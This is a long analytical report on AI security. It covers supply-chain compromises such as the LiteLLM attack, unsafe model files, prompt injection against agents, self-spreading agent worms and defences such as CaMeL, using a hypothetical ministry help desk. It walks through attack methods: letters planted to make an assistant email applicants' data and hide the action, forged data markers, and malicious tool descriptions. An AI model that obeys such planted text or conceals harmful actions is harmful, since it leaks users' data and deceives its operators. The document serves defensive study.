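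The Record's *Australia charges two men for TeamPCP supply-chain hacking spree* reports that Australian police arrested two men in Perth, aged 21 and 23, on 26 August and charged them with a combined 14 offences. The FBI described the younger man as TeamPCP's alleged leader. He told KrebsOnSecurity in July that he had stopped committing crimes for the gang in March, just before the LiteLLM attack, and that someone else had taken over. A court refused him bail, and both men were to stay in custody until a hearing on 18 September. The FBI said it was investigating other people in several countries.

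TeamPCP seems to have made little money. Its alleged leader said he had earned about $20,000 in total. According to DCOD, the gang struggled to turn its stolen access into ransoms and partnered with another gang, ShinyHunters, which diverted the payments. An undercover analyst from Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm, had been in one of TeamPCP's private chat groups since March. Mandiant warned cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft directly, so they could cancel stolen keys in bulk before the gang used them.

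A state could have used the same keys to spy for years, and North Korean hackers have already used this kind of route. CrowdStrike attributes the compromise of Axios, a component that programs use to make web requests, to a North Korean group. As with LiteLLM, the attackers only needed to be able to publish under a trusted name, and the victims' machines then downloaded the malicious code. In the Mastra attack, the hackers got that ability through a maintainer's account, whereas TeamPCP stole a publishing key from a build system. A registry that checks only the account or key cannot tell either kind of intruder from the rightful publisher.

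The North Korean attackers in these cases seem to have wanted money, as TeamPCP did. The cases therefore show that a state-backed group can get in this way, but not that one has done so to spy on AI services. A spy might also be harder to catch. Charlie Eriksen of the security firm Aikido told KrebsOnSecurity that groups like TeamPCP take risks that an intelligence service would consider unacceptable. A more careful attacker would probably have tested the code enough to find the bug that crashed McMahon's machine, and might have made the code steal only from a few chosen victims.

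### Open servers and unsafe model files

An attacker can get into an inference server that requires no login without stealing anything first. The best-documented example involves Ray, free software that spreads AI work across many machines. Ray's control interface accepted jobs from anyone who could reach it, because its developer, Anyscale, expected operators to keep it on a private network, but many put it on the public internet. In March 2024 the security firm Oligo reported a campaign it named ShadowRay, in which intruders had been submitting their own jobs for months, using victims' processors to mine cryptocurrency and collecting passwords and keys.

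Anyscale disputed that Ray had a vulnerability because it was working as designed. The remedy is for operators to require a login and keep such interfaces off the public internet. These attacks may also be connected to LiteLLM. *TeamPCP Traced Back to 2020 Cryptojacking Operation* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Oligo has linked TeamPCP to a later wave of them, ShadowRay 2.0, and to cryptocurrency-mining infrastructure dating back to 2020. If Oligo is right, the gang was breaking into exposed AI systems before it attacked their suppliers.

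Attackers can also get in through model files, because some file formats can contain code as well as weights. Python's pickle format stores instructions for rebuilding saved objects, and a program that loads the file carries out those instructions, including any that an attacker has added. In February 2024 the security firm JFrog reported finding about 100 models with malicious code on Hugging Face. One opened a connection that gave someone elsewhere control of any machine that loaded it. The case is good evidence that such files were circulating, but JFrog thought the person who uploaded that model might have been a researcher, so it is weak evidence of harm to victims.

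The defence is to store the model in a format that holds no code, such as safetensors, which Hugging Face developed. A safetensors file contains only the model's weights and a short description of how they are arranged, so loading it doesn't run anything. This protects the machine but not the model's behaviour, because weights that someone has corrupted with poisoned training data still load normally.

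A model also usually comes with a chat template, a short script that wraps each conversation in the markers the model learned in training, such as the marker that opens the user's turn. The template handles every request, so an attacker who edits it can add hidden instructions to all of them, or only to those that mention a chosen subject. The attack leaves the weights unchanged, so any test that checks only the weights will pass. The firm Pillar Security demonstrated this attack in 2025, but that is not evidence that criminals or states have used it. To defend against it, operators should compare the template with the developer's original, even when the weights are in a safe format.

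### Which defences would have stopped the LiteLLM attack?

CloudSEK summarised the chain as "one unrevoked token, three tools deep". Several common defences would have broken it at different points. The table pairs each weakness with its defence and includes those from the last few paragraphs.

| Weakness | Defence | Would it have stopped the LiteLLM chain? |
|---|---|---|
| Aqua replaced its stolen credentials gradually | Cancel all of them at once; use credentials that expire within minutes or hours | Yes, at the first link, if the intruder had no way to steal fresh ones |
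| LiteLLM's build system fetched Trivy without specifying an exact copy | Fix the component to a fingerprint of its contents | Yes, at the second link, if LiteLLM had chosen a clean copy |
| The scanner could read the publishing keys | Run each build step in its own environment | Yes, at the third link: Trivy would have run but found no publishing key |
| The publishing keys were long-lived | Issue a temporary key only for the release step | Yes, at the third link, provided the scanner could not request one |
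| Anyone with the key could publish to PyPI | Sign releases, and have users check the signature | Only for users who checked, and only if the signing key was out of the scanner's reach |
| Users installed the newest LiteLLM automatically | Fix the version; wait several days before updating | Yes, for those users |
| Infected machines could contact any web address | Allow connections only to a list of approved addresses | It would have blocked this theft, but not the infection |
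| Inference servers accept jobs without a login | Require a login; keep the server off the public internet | No |
| Model files can contain code | Use a format that stores only numbers | No |
| Templates can change separately from the weights | Compare them with the developer's original | No |

The best evidence for any of these defences comes from LiteLLM's customers. The company distributes its gateway as a Docker image, a ready-made package that fixes the version of every component. LiteLLM reports that customers running the official image were unaffected, while anyone who installed LiteLLM from PyPI that day without fixing a version could have received the malicious code. The comparison is close to a natural experiment because both groups used the same product on the same day. The image also protected some of the most valuable targets, because a central gateway holds more keys than a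 copy of LiteLLM inside one small program.

Specifying a software component by its fingerprint is safer than specifying it by its version number. The fingerprint, or hash, is a short string calculated from the file's contents, and in practice any change to the file changes the string. When TeamPCP moved Trivy's tags, a project that requested an old, trusted version by its tag would have received the new malicious code under the old name. The FBI therefore advises projects that use GitHub's build service to specify components by fingerprint rather than by tag.

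Waiting before updating would also have helped, if the wait was long enough. PyPI removed the malicious LiteLLM packages on the day they appeared, so even a one-day delay would have protected users. Trivy would have required a longer delay. A seven-day delay, which the FBI gives as an example, would have blocked a Trivy release published on 19 March until 26 March, two days after the attack on LiteLLM. The three-day delay that GitHub introduced in July for its automatic updating tool would have ended on 22 March, two days before that attack. Neither delay would reliably catch a moved tag, which can make new code look old.

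Delay also holds back genuine security fixes, so an operator needs a way to make exceptions for urgent ones. It helps only if someone else finds the problem before the delay ends. If a state-backed group published a backdoor that nobody noticed for a month, a seven-day wait would not stop it.

Restricting outbound connections works even when nobody has noticed the attack, because it stops stolen secrets from leaving. Trend Micro believes an approved list of addresses would have caught the LiteLLM theft. The list has to contain exact addresses, because the attackers used one name that resembled LiteLLM's and another that included the name of Checkmarx, a real security company, and a loose rule might have let both through. The FBI says TeamPCP's worm could also use stolen GitHub credentials to create code repositories in victims' accounts. Most software companies have to allow connections to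 GitHub, so an address list offers less protection against an attacker who sends data there.

Separating the build steps was probably LiteLLM's most valuable fix, because it would have worked even if nobody knew Trivy was compromised. Dholakia and Jaff announced that change within days, along with temporary publishing credentials and a waiting period for new components. LiteLLM resumed releases on 30 March from a rebuilt system and now signs its Docker images.

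A customer can't make such changes for its suppliers. If the invented ministry's help desk ran on LiteLLM, the ministry could use the official image, wait before updating and restrict where the gateway can connect, but it could not cancel Aqua's tokens or reorganise LiteLLM's build system. Before signing a contract, the ministry could ask how the supplier protects its publishing keys. It would have to ask the same about the supplier's own tools, since LiteLLM lost its key through a security scanner it had installed.

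## Can text that a model reads take control of it?

Text that a model reads can sometimes take control of it. The gang that compromised LiteLLM needed a stolen publishing key, but prompt injection requires no key and no change to any software. The attacker only has to get text into the model's context, where the model may follow it as if the operator or the user had written it. In some tests, the most resistant models now ignore almost every attack, but in others, an automated attacker that has practised on the test scenarios still succeeds most of the time.

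### From a letter to an unwanted email

In the simplest form, direct prompt injection, the attacker types instructions into the chat. For example, a visitor to the ministry's help desk tells the assistant to ignore the ministry's rules and confirm her grant. Her message joins the system prompt in the context, and if the model gives it more weight than the system prompt, it tells her the grant is confirmed. This affects only her own conversation, so the harm is usually limited, although a screenshot of the false approval could embarrass the ministry.

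In an indirect injection, the attacker and the user are different people, and the user does nothing wrong:

1. The attacker posts a letter asking an ordinary question about late grants. One paragraph addresses the assistant and tells it to email the current applicant's details to an outside address.
2. The ministry scans and files the letter, and the search index adds it like any other document.
3. Three weeks later, another applicant asks why her grant is late. The attacker's passage is also about late grants, so the index returns it.
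4. The software puts the passage into the context with the system prompt, the question and the applicant's details. The model has learned in training to carry out instructions, and it may now produce a request to the email tool.
5. The tool receives a correctly formed request and sends the message. The model then writes a polite answer about processing times, which is all the applicant sees.

Any of these steps can fail. The index may return other passages, or the model may treat the paragraph as part of a letter and continue its task. The attacker can improve the odds with little effort by posting more letters on more subjects. The harm a successful letter does depends on what the ministry lets the email tool do. A letter that gives no instructions can also mislead by stating a false rule.

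*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) credits the distinction between direct and indirect injection to Perez and Ribeiro (2022) and Greshake and colleagues (2023). Researchers have since demonstrated indirect injection against many working products. In June 2025, for example, the security firm Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers questions from a company's emails and files. An outsider only had to send an employee an email. If the employee later asked Copilot about a related subject, it could retrieve the email, follow the instructions in it and put confidential text from its context into the web address of an image. The employee's browser would then request the image, sending the text to the attacker without the employee clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it had affected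 no customers.

None of the state-backed intrusions described earlier depended on indirect injection. The evidence about how well it works comes from researchers, competitions and developers' own tests.

### Why blocking known phrases does not work

Searching incoming text for phrases from past attacks can miss new attacks, because an attacker can reword an instruction, translate it or put it in a picture. GOV.UK Chat uses fixed patterns to catch phone and card numbers, which works because those numbers, unlike instructions, have a fixed form. The EchoLeak email was written as if to its human recipient and never mentioned an AI assistant, which helped it get past the classifier Microsoft used to detect injections.

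Ordinary documents also often contain instructions. An applicant's letter might say, "Please send a copy of the decision to my solicitor." Whether that is an attack depends on who wrote it and whose decision the assistant sends, and a phrase filter can't determine either. Even a good filter would produce many false alarms. Suppose the ministry receives 10,000 letters a month and one of them contains an attack. If the filter wrongly flags 1% of ordinary letters, staff would have to check about 100 harmless letters to find at most one attack.

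Attackers also have many methods to choose from. Dziemian and colleagues sorted the attempts in a large public competition into 27 strategies. Attempts that used the most successful strategy, imitating the model's own reasoning, worked 4.3% of the time. The next two strategies had success rates of 4.1% and 4.0%, so even if a filter blocked the best one completely, attackers could switch to another that works almost as often.

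### What a public competition measured

That competition is the most detailed public measurement of indirect injection. The security company Gray Swan ran it over three weeks with AI developers and the British and American governments' AI institutes, and published the results in March 2026. The 464 participants competed for $40,000 in prizes and made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, of which 8,648 (about 3.2%) succeeded.

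In each of the 41 scenarios, an agent had a harmless task and the participant could insert text in one place. In one scenario, a user asks the agent to check an inbox for urgent messages, and the participant controls the text of a marketing email. The participant tries to make the agent mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. In every scenario, the harmful action was related to the agent's task, so it did not look obviously out of place.

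An attack usually had to pass two checks to count as a success. A program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action. A judge then scored the agent's final answer from 0 to 10 on up to three criteria, and the attack had to score above 7 on each. One criterion was always concealment, meaning the answer must not reveal the planted text or the harmful action. Seven scenarios used only the program, and two used only the judge.

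Dziemian and colleagues report that the share of attack attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The concealment rule makes these rates lower than the rates at which agents did harm. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and about 53% of those also passed the judge, which gives the published 8.5%. The 16% is more relevant for the help desk, because an assistant that mentions the leak afterwards has still sent an applicant's details to a stranger.

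Whether we count attempts or scenarios matters even more. Opus 4.5 resisted 99.5% of attempts, yet participants beat it at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds. They beat Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. Participants also kept succeeding at a fairly steady rate as attempts accumulated, so they had not run out of ideas by the end.

Attacks succeeded most often against agents that used tools such as shopping, healthcare and finance systems, at 4.8% of attempts, compared with 2.5% for coding agents. The help desk is closer to the first group. More capable models were not reliably safer. The correlation between a model's score on a hard science test and how often attacks on it succeeded was weak and not statistically significant (r = −0.31, p = 0.3). For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the Chinese model Kimi K2 had similar science scores, but attacks succeeded against them in 8.5% and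 4.8% of attempts. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that the developer's training methods matter more than general ability, and these figures support that conclusion.

The conditions favoured the attackers, because participants could read the whole conversation up to the point of attack and knew exactly which action to cause. Someone posting a letter to a ministry would have to guess. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their success rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. The bound does not cover every real situation, because participants could not hold a longer exchange with the agent and most of the models ran with extended reasoning switched off.

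### What an attacker gains from trying again

Most published rates describe a single attempt. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives rates for repeated attempts, taken from another Gray Swan test that used very strong attacks. A single attempt against Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time. The rate of at least one success rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with a hundred.

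If each attempt independently had the same chance *p* of working, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts works would be 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With *p* at 4.7%, that gives about 38% for ten attempts and 99% for a hundred. The measured figures are lower, and the gap grows with the number of attempts.

The likely reason is that the 4.7% average combines two kinds of scenario. In some, the model fails fairly often, so repeated attempts soon succeed. In others, it hardly ever fails, so a hundred attempts achieve little more than one. The data fit well with a very simple version of this explanation, in which attacks never work in 37% of scenarios and work 7.5% of the time in the remaining 63%. One attempt would then succeed 4.7% of the time overall, ten attempts 34% and a hundred attempts 63%. Three numbers are too few to establish that the real division is so neat. Even in scenarios where a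 hundred attempts of this kind would fail, a new kind of attack might succeed.

Claude Opus 4.6 shows a similar pattern. According to the technology news site VentureBeat, when the model operated a computer through its screen, a single attack attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate rose to 78.6% by the 200th attempt. If the attempts had been independent, success would have been practically certain long before then. Safeguards reduced the rate after 200 attempts to 57.1%. The two 200-attempt rates match 11 and 8 scenarios out of 14, the number in Anthropic's later tests of this kind, so the safeguards may have protected only three more scenarios. In a constrained coding environment, all 200 attempts against the same model failed.

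A patient state attacker therefore gains much less from sending a hundredth letter to the same ministry than from sending the first. The attacker would do better to write to a hundred ministries or look for a new method.

An attacker can also practise in private. Anyone can rent the commercial models, so a state-backed group could build its own imitation of the help desk, make thousands of attempts against it and post the ministry a single letter that had already worked. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same models, those against the Claude and GPT families worked again at least half the time. An attack rehearsed on a close copy of the target could therefore be much more likely to succeed than the 0.5% average suggests.

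An attacker who doesn't know which model the ministry rents can rehearse the letter against the most resistant one and expect it to work on many weaker ones. The 44 attacks in the rerun that had worked on Opus 4.5 also worked on the other models 44–81% of the time, depending on the model. None of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, a less resistant model from Alibaba, worked on Opus 4.5.

Anthropic points out that one attack can also reach many targets, since an email sent to a thousand inboxes threatens every agent that summarises it. At a success rate of 0.1%, a thousand unrelated attacks would produce about one success on average. A thousand copies of one email would tend to succeed or fail together, because the same text either exploits a weakness in the model or does not. Most such mailings would achieve nothing, but an occasional one might fool a large share of the agents that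 read it.

Anthropic argues that real attackers usually don't know the details of the system they attack, and that repeated attempts make detection more likely. Both points are fair, but less reassuring when the attacker is a state. A government could learn how a help desk works from a contractor or from a public record, such as the one DSIT published about GOV.UK Chat.

### Training, marking and screening

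Developers defend the model itself mainly through training. They can create practice tasks that contain planted instructions and reward the model for finishing the user's task without following them. This makes the model less likely to follow planted instructions, but it still might.

Resistance to injection can improve greatly from one model to the next. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, a document of test results released with the model, Anthropic reports on attacks against agents using a web browser. With all injection safeguards switched off and both models using extended reasoning, 31.5% of attempts succeeded against Opus 4.8 and 3.7% against Opus 5.

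But a newer or more powerful model is not always more resistant. In the same test, attempts against Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic restricts because of its hacking ability, worked 29.7% of the time, compared with 0.9% for the less powerful Sonnet 5. Training a model specifically to resist injection has limits too. Meta did this with SecAlign-70B, but Dziemian and colleagues include it among the open-weight models that were generally less robust in the competition.

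A second defence is to mark untrusted text. The operator's software can put each retrieved letter between special markers and tell the model that everything inside is data. An attacker can respond by including a fake closing marker in the letter, so that the text after it appears to be outside the markers. Faking markers and other syntax was one of the more effective strategies against both Claude and GPT models in the competition. The operator can prevent forged markers by choosing a random marker for each request, which the attacker cannot guess. However, the model still reads the marked text and may follow instructions in it.

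The third defence is to add classifiers, which are separate models or detectors that label text or actions as safe or suspicious. Many of Anthropic's products use classifiers it calls probes to check what a tool returns before the model acts on it. A setting called auto mode adds another classifier, which blocks dangerous actions that the model requests. An attack then has to get past the probes and also make the model request an action that the second classifier allows.

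With auto mode on, the success rate against Opus 4.8 in the browser test fell from 31.5% of attempts to 0.08%, or one attempt out of 1,290. No attempt worked against Opus 5 in any of the 129 scenarios. None worked against Mythos 5 either, even though that model was easy to fool without safeguards, so the classifiers must have provided most of its protection.

Zero successes in 129 scenarios rules out, with 95% confidence, a true success rate much above 2.3%, though the rate could still be above zero. If an attacker could beat the system in 2.3% of scenarios like these, a test of 129 would still find no successes about 5% of the time. This limit applies to real attacks only if they resemble the ones in the test.

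Probes seem to help less when an agent works through screenshots. In a separate July test of agents that operate a computer through its screen, probes reduced the share of attack attempts that succeeded against Opus 4.8 from 7.1% to 5.1%, compared with a reduction from 7.0% to 2.1% in the coding test.

### Do defences survive an attacker who adapts?

A static test runs a fixed collection of attacks against a defence, while an adaptive test lets the tester see what fails and revise the attacks, as a determined attacker would. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, published in October 2025, Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each of 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The originally reported attack success rates were near zero for most of these defences, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

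Anthropic cites that paper as a reason for testing against attackers who adapt. Its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1, which also covers older models, shows how much the attacker affects whether such text can take control of a model. The table gives the card's figures for Opus 5 with extended reasoning on. The success rates are shares of attempts.

| Test | Source of the attacks | Success rate without injection safeguards | Success rate with safeguards | Scenarios beaten at least once, with safeguards |
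|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan benchmark, one attempt | Stored attacks from past competitions | 0.4% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Web browser, 10 attempts per scenario | Testers' attacks developed against the older Opus 4.7 | 2.09% | 0% | 0 of 110 |
| Computer screen, 200 attempts per scenario | Automated attacker optimised on the test scenarios | 0.18% | 0.18% | 1 of 14 |
| Coding, 200 attempts per scenario | Automated attacker trained on the test scenarios against earlier Claude models | 2.68% | 0.39% | 11 of 40 |
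| Coding, 200 attempts per scenario | Stronger version, trained for longer on more varied attacks | 90.93% | 18.21% | 40 of 40 |

The two coding rows use the same 40 scenarios, and the success rate rose from under 3% to over 90% when Gray Swan improved its attacker. Probes stopped most of the stronger attacks, but at least one attack still succeeded in every scenario within 200 attempts. Anthropic calls this a "highly permissive threat model", because the attacker had trained on the scenarios it was tested on. The 90% rate is therefore a poor guide to ordinary use, but it is harder to dismiss when the attacker is a government that can build a copy of its target and practise for months.

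The browser results do not resolve the point Nasr and colleagues raised either. Testers developed the September version's attacks against Opus 4.7, and Anthropic then ran them against the newer models. The absence of successful attacks shows that auto mode stops attacks designed to beat an older model, but not how it would perform against an attacker who studied it and revised their text until something got through.

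Even adding newer attacks to a static test can change the result. In July, an attacker with 15 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark had a 2.0% chance of succeeding against Opus 5. By September, the benchmark had nine more scenarios and 670 fairly recent attacks drawn from Gray Swan's competitions, and the figure for Opus 5 was 4.8%. Fable 5.1 did better, at 1.0%. The strongest model from another developer, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, was at 9.2%, and most of the others were between 24% and 53%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was at 20.0% in July. Google and OpenAI have released newer models since, so these figures are a poor guide to how the companies compare now.

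The newest defences therefore only partly answer Nasr and colleagues. They have made attacks much harder in several settings, and some adaptive attackers still rarely succeed. But in coding, a better attacker undid most of the apparent progress. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* notes that OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) similarly argues that prevention is impossible in general, but that developers are getting much better at blocking specific cases.

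The summary in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every injection test, but warns that the model is more likely than its predecessors to follow some malicious instructions. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026), Haiku 5.5, a cheaper and faster model that a ministry might prefer, largely matched Anthropic's leading models against adaptive attackers in coding and computer use. It was less resistant than Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 on a separate Gray Swan benchmark, mostly when it worked through a screen.

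One safeguard can also weaken another. Fable 5.1 has a classifier that blocks risky cybersecurity requests, and when it blocks one, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead. In the first coding test, 95% of the requests that received a valid response went to Opus 4.8 this way. About 9.8% of the attacks on those requests worked, while none worked on the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered. The stronger attacker also succeeded only on requests that went to Opus 4.8, and failed on all 2,826 that Fable 5.1 answered.

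This is encouraging evidence about Fable 5.1, but the comparison is not quite fair. The classifier decided which requests each model received, so Fable 5.1 may have faced the less aggressive ones. The distinction matters little to users, because an attack on the older model, Opus 4.8, still reaches their files. Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 60% fewer cybersecurity requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing. Blocked requests still go to Opus 4.8, but there should be fewer of them.

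## Once one part is taken over, how far does the failure spread?

A failure can spread to everything the captured component has permission to change, and from there to any component that relies on its output. When an attacker uses a planted letter to take control of the help desk's model, they gain only the powers the ministry had already given the assistant. If those powers are broad, they may be enough to expose every applicant.

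### Permissions and shared keys

In the simplest case, every tool works as built, and recipients trust the help desk's emails because they come from the ministry's address. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly by six cybersecurity agencies from five countries, illustrates the danger with a hypothetical purchasing agent. An organisation gives the agent access to its finance systems, email and contracts, and reviews these permissions only once, when it installs the agent. An attacker then compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, and can use it to alter contracts and approve payments. The payments look legitimate because the logs record them under the agent's trusted identity.

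Shared credentials can let an attacker who takes over one agent reach systems that the agent never needed. Suppose the help desk, the search index and the grant-payment system all log in with the same key. An attacker who gets the key from the least protected of the three can use the other two. The guidance therefore recommends a separate identity for each agent and credentials that expire when a job ends. It also recommends checking permissions at every request, because an agent that relies on an approval granted at start-up may keep access it should have lost.

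Bugs in an agent's tools can give an attacker more access than the agent itself was given. Dehghantanha cites a study that found 19 flaws that let attackers run their own code, spread across 11 agent frameworks. On a server with such a flaw, an attacker who controls the model could go from sending unwanted email to reading every password stored there.

### Malicious tools and extensions

An agent chooses tools by their descriptions, which a malicious tool's maker can exploit. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often, and that attackers publish tools under names resembling legitimate ones. The maker can also put instructions in the description that change how the agent uses its other tools. For example, the description of a translation tool might say that the agent must pass every letter through the tool before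 answering. The help desk would then send private letters to the tool's maker, even though its search and email tools were not malicious.

One defence is to keep the descriptions from influencing one another while the agent plans. *Think Twice Before You Act* (2026) describes Tool-Guard, which does this through isolated planning and uses about 1.4 times as many tokens as an undefended agent.

A real case involved the same kind of tool as the help desk's. A package called postmark-mcp let AI agents send messages through Postmark, a commercial email service that had no part in making it. The first 15 versions worked as advertised, but in September 2025 the security firm Koi Security reported that the next version had added a single line that sent a blind copy of every message to an address the publisher controlled. Developers were downloading the package about 1,500 times a week. Koi assumed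 that a fifth of those downloads were in active use, and so estimated that the package affected about 300 organisations.

The attack did not have to fool any model. The agents picked a suitable tool and used it correctly, so a model more resistant to injection would have leaked just as much. Pinning an older version would have protected existing users. Koi did not attribute the package to a state, but the method would suit a state willing to wait, since publishing 15 harmless releases is an easy way to earn trust.

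### Messages that spread from agent to agent

Agents also send text to one another, and the receiving agent may treat that text as an instruction. A planted prompt can therefore copy itself from one agent to the next. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) credits an earlier experiment, Morris II, with showing that such prompts could spread through AI applications.

Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *AgentWorm*, tested a self-spreading prompt on OpenClaw, a free agent that people run on their own machines and connect to their messaging apps. OpenClaw had more than 40,000 active copies. The researchers ran unmodified copies on an isolated network, with five different models. They delivered the prompt through a web page, a malicious add-on or a direct message, and gave it one of three kinds of harmful task. They ran each combination of model, delivery method and task 50 times, for a total of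 2,250 trials. A trial succeeded only if the prompt got into the victim's startup instructions, its harmful task ran after a restart, and the victim then passed the prompt on during an ordinary conversation. The infected agent had up to three attempts in each trial.

The attack succeeded in 63% of all trials, ranging from 40% with the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 to 84% with MiniMax M2.5. Malicious add-ons worked in 82% of trials, direct messages in 55% and web pages in 51%. In tests that stopped after five hops, add-ons carried the infection 4.8 hops on average. Direct messages carried it only 3.0 hops, because each model slightly reworded the prompt and made the instructions vaguer.

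An infection grows when each infected agent infects more than one other on average. If an infected agent meets *k* uninfected agents and each meeting passes on the infection with probability *s*, it infects an average of *k* × *s* agents. At a success rate of 63%, two meetings are enough (2 × 0.63 = 1.26), if operators clean up few infections. Zhang and colleagues assumed five meetings per round and projected that at least 95% of OpenClaw copies would be infected at any time, even if operators cleaned up 5% of infections each round.

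This projection is much weaker evidence than the trials. The number five is an assumption, and the researchers accept that human observers and busy chat channels would slow a real outbreak. The trials included no Claude, GPT or Gemini model, so the 63% may not apply to agents built on the most resistant models. No state or criminal group took part in the research.

The defence results are more useful. Zhang and colleagues tested three kinds of defence on four of the models:

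- Written warnings in the agent's instructions reduced the success rate from 65% of trials to 37% at best.
- Restricting which commands the agent could run stopped the harmful tasks, but infected agents still passed the prompt on in 70% of trials.
- A sandbox, an isolated environment that discards file changes when the session ends, reduced the success rate to zero.

The sandbox worked because this prompt had to make a lasting change to the agent's startup file. A sandbox would not stop a compromised help desk from sending a harmful email within a single session. Few operators seem to use one. Of 82 readable OpenClaw configuration files that the researchers found on GitHub, 51 required a login and none turned the sandbox on. However, only 14 of the files they collected came from active deployments, so this is weak evidence about real use.

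### The same letter under two permission schemes

Least privilege means giving each person or program only the access its task needs. Suppose the planted letter has taken control of the help desk's model. If the ministry gave the assistant broad access, it can read every file and email anyone. With narrow access, it can only draft replies to the person who asked. Ordinary software fills in the recipient from that person's login, and an official reads the draft before sending it.

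| | Broad scheme | Narrow scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Worst leak | Every applicant's file goes to the attacker | The attacker's address has nowhere to go |
| Worst false message | A notice to all applicants in the ministry's name | A wrong deadline or a link to a fake payment page, in one reply |
| People one success can harm | All applicants, within minutes | One per conversation, if the official misses it |
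| Spread to other agents | Any assistant that reads the ministry's email | Only an assistant that reads the applicant's reply |
| Can the ministry undo it? | No, once the email has gone | Yes, by deleting the draft |

The letter and the model are the same under both schemes, and so is the attacker's success in taking control. Only the permissions differ.

The narrow scheme still has a gap if the assistant can search everybody's letters. An attacker could post the letter, then log in as an applicant and ask a question. The draft would go to the attacker, as the "person who asked", and could contain other people's details. As well as limiting where the assistant writes, the ministry would need to limit what it reads, for example to published guidance and the current applicant's own file. The drafts should also be plain text, because the EchoLeak attack on Microsoft's Copilot leaked data through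 the address of an image.

### How CaMeL separates planning from reading

The help desk can work with narrow permissions because its replies always go to the same person. An office assistant that reads outsiders' email and writes to many people needs broader permissions. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) proposes six designs for such agents, all of which assume that the model can be fooled. In all six, once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any harmful action.

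One of the simpler designs gives each document to a separate model that has no tools. If the task is to find this month's invoices, for example, each model answers only yes or no, and the software collects the documents marked yes. A malicious document can cause its model to wrongly mark it as an invoice, but it can't affect how any other document is read.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, is a more general design. It builds on a proposal by the programmer Simon Willison to divide the work between two models. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains it with a request to send Bob the document he asked for in the last meeting, where the meeting notes contain both Bob's address and the document's name. CaMeL handles the request as follows:

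1. A planning model receives the user's request and nothing else. It writes a short program that finds the notes, extracts the name and address, fetches the document and sends it.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools. It stores the notes under a label, and the planning model never sees their contents.
3. A second model reads the notes and extracts the name and address. It has no tools, and its answer has to fit a set format, such as an email address.
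4. The interpreter attaches tags to each piece of data, recording where it came from and who may see it. Anything derived from the notes inherits their tags.
5. Before each tool runs, the interpreter checks the tags against the operator's rules. If the rules trust Bob's address, the email goes out. If they don't, the software can ask the user for approval.

If an attacker plants an instruction in the notes to send all files to a stranger, the second model may try to obey it, but it has no tool for sending anything. The instruction also can't add a step to the plan, because the plan already exists. *CaMeLoT* (2026) summarizes the design as one in which an injection can only alter the value of a variable. The attacker might still make the second model return a stranger's address in place of Bob's. Willison's original proposal had no defense against this substitution, so CaMeL adds the tags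 and rules.

### What CaMeL costs

Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 office, banking, messaging and travel tasks. According to *Prompt Injection 2.0* (2025), CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) gives 67%, the figure in the first version of the CaMeL paper. Debenedetti and colleagues also report that, on the median task, CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent.

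The seven-point loss is close to a best case. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) lists a 54% completion rate on AgentDojo tasks for the older model GPT-4o with CaMeL. In the paper's own runs, GPT-4o completed 83% without CaMeL. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 112 multi-step professional tasks that several agents shared. CaMeL lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

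Much of the loss comes from CaMeL's planner having to write the whole program before it sees any result, whereas an ordinary agent looks at each result and then decides what to do next. This is hardest for agents that operate a computer through its screen. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, found that these agents' plans needed about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with five calls and four branches on AgentDojo. Their version of CaMeL kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models.

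### What gets past CaMeL

CaMeL protects an agent's choice of actions better than the content of those actions. If a user asks an agent to email today's schedule to her manager, an injection in the calendar can't change the recipient, but Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that it can rewrite the body of the message. A help desk built this way could still send an applicant a false rule. Tallam and Miller add that a summary may include a planted instruction, which the person reading it then carries out.

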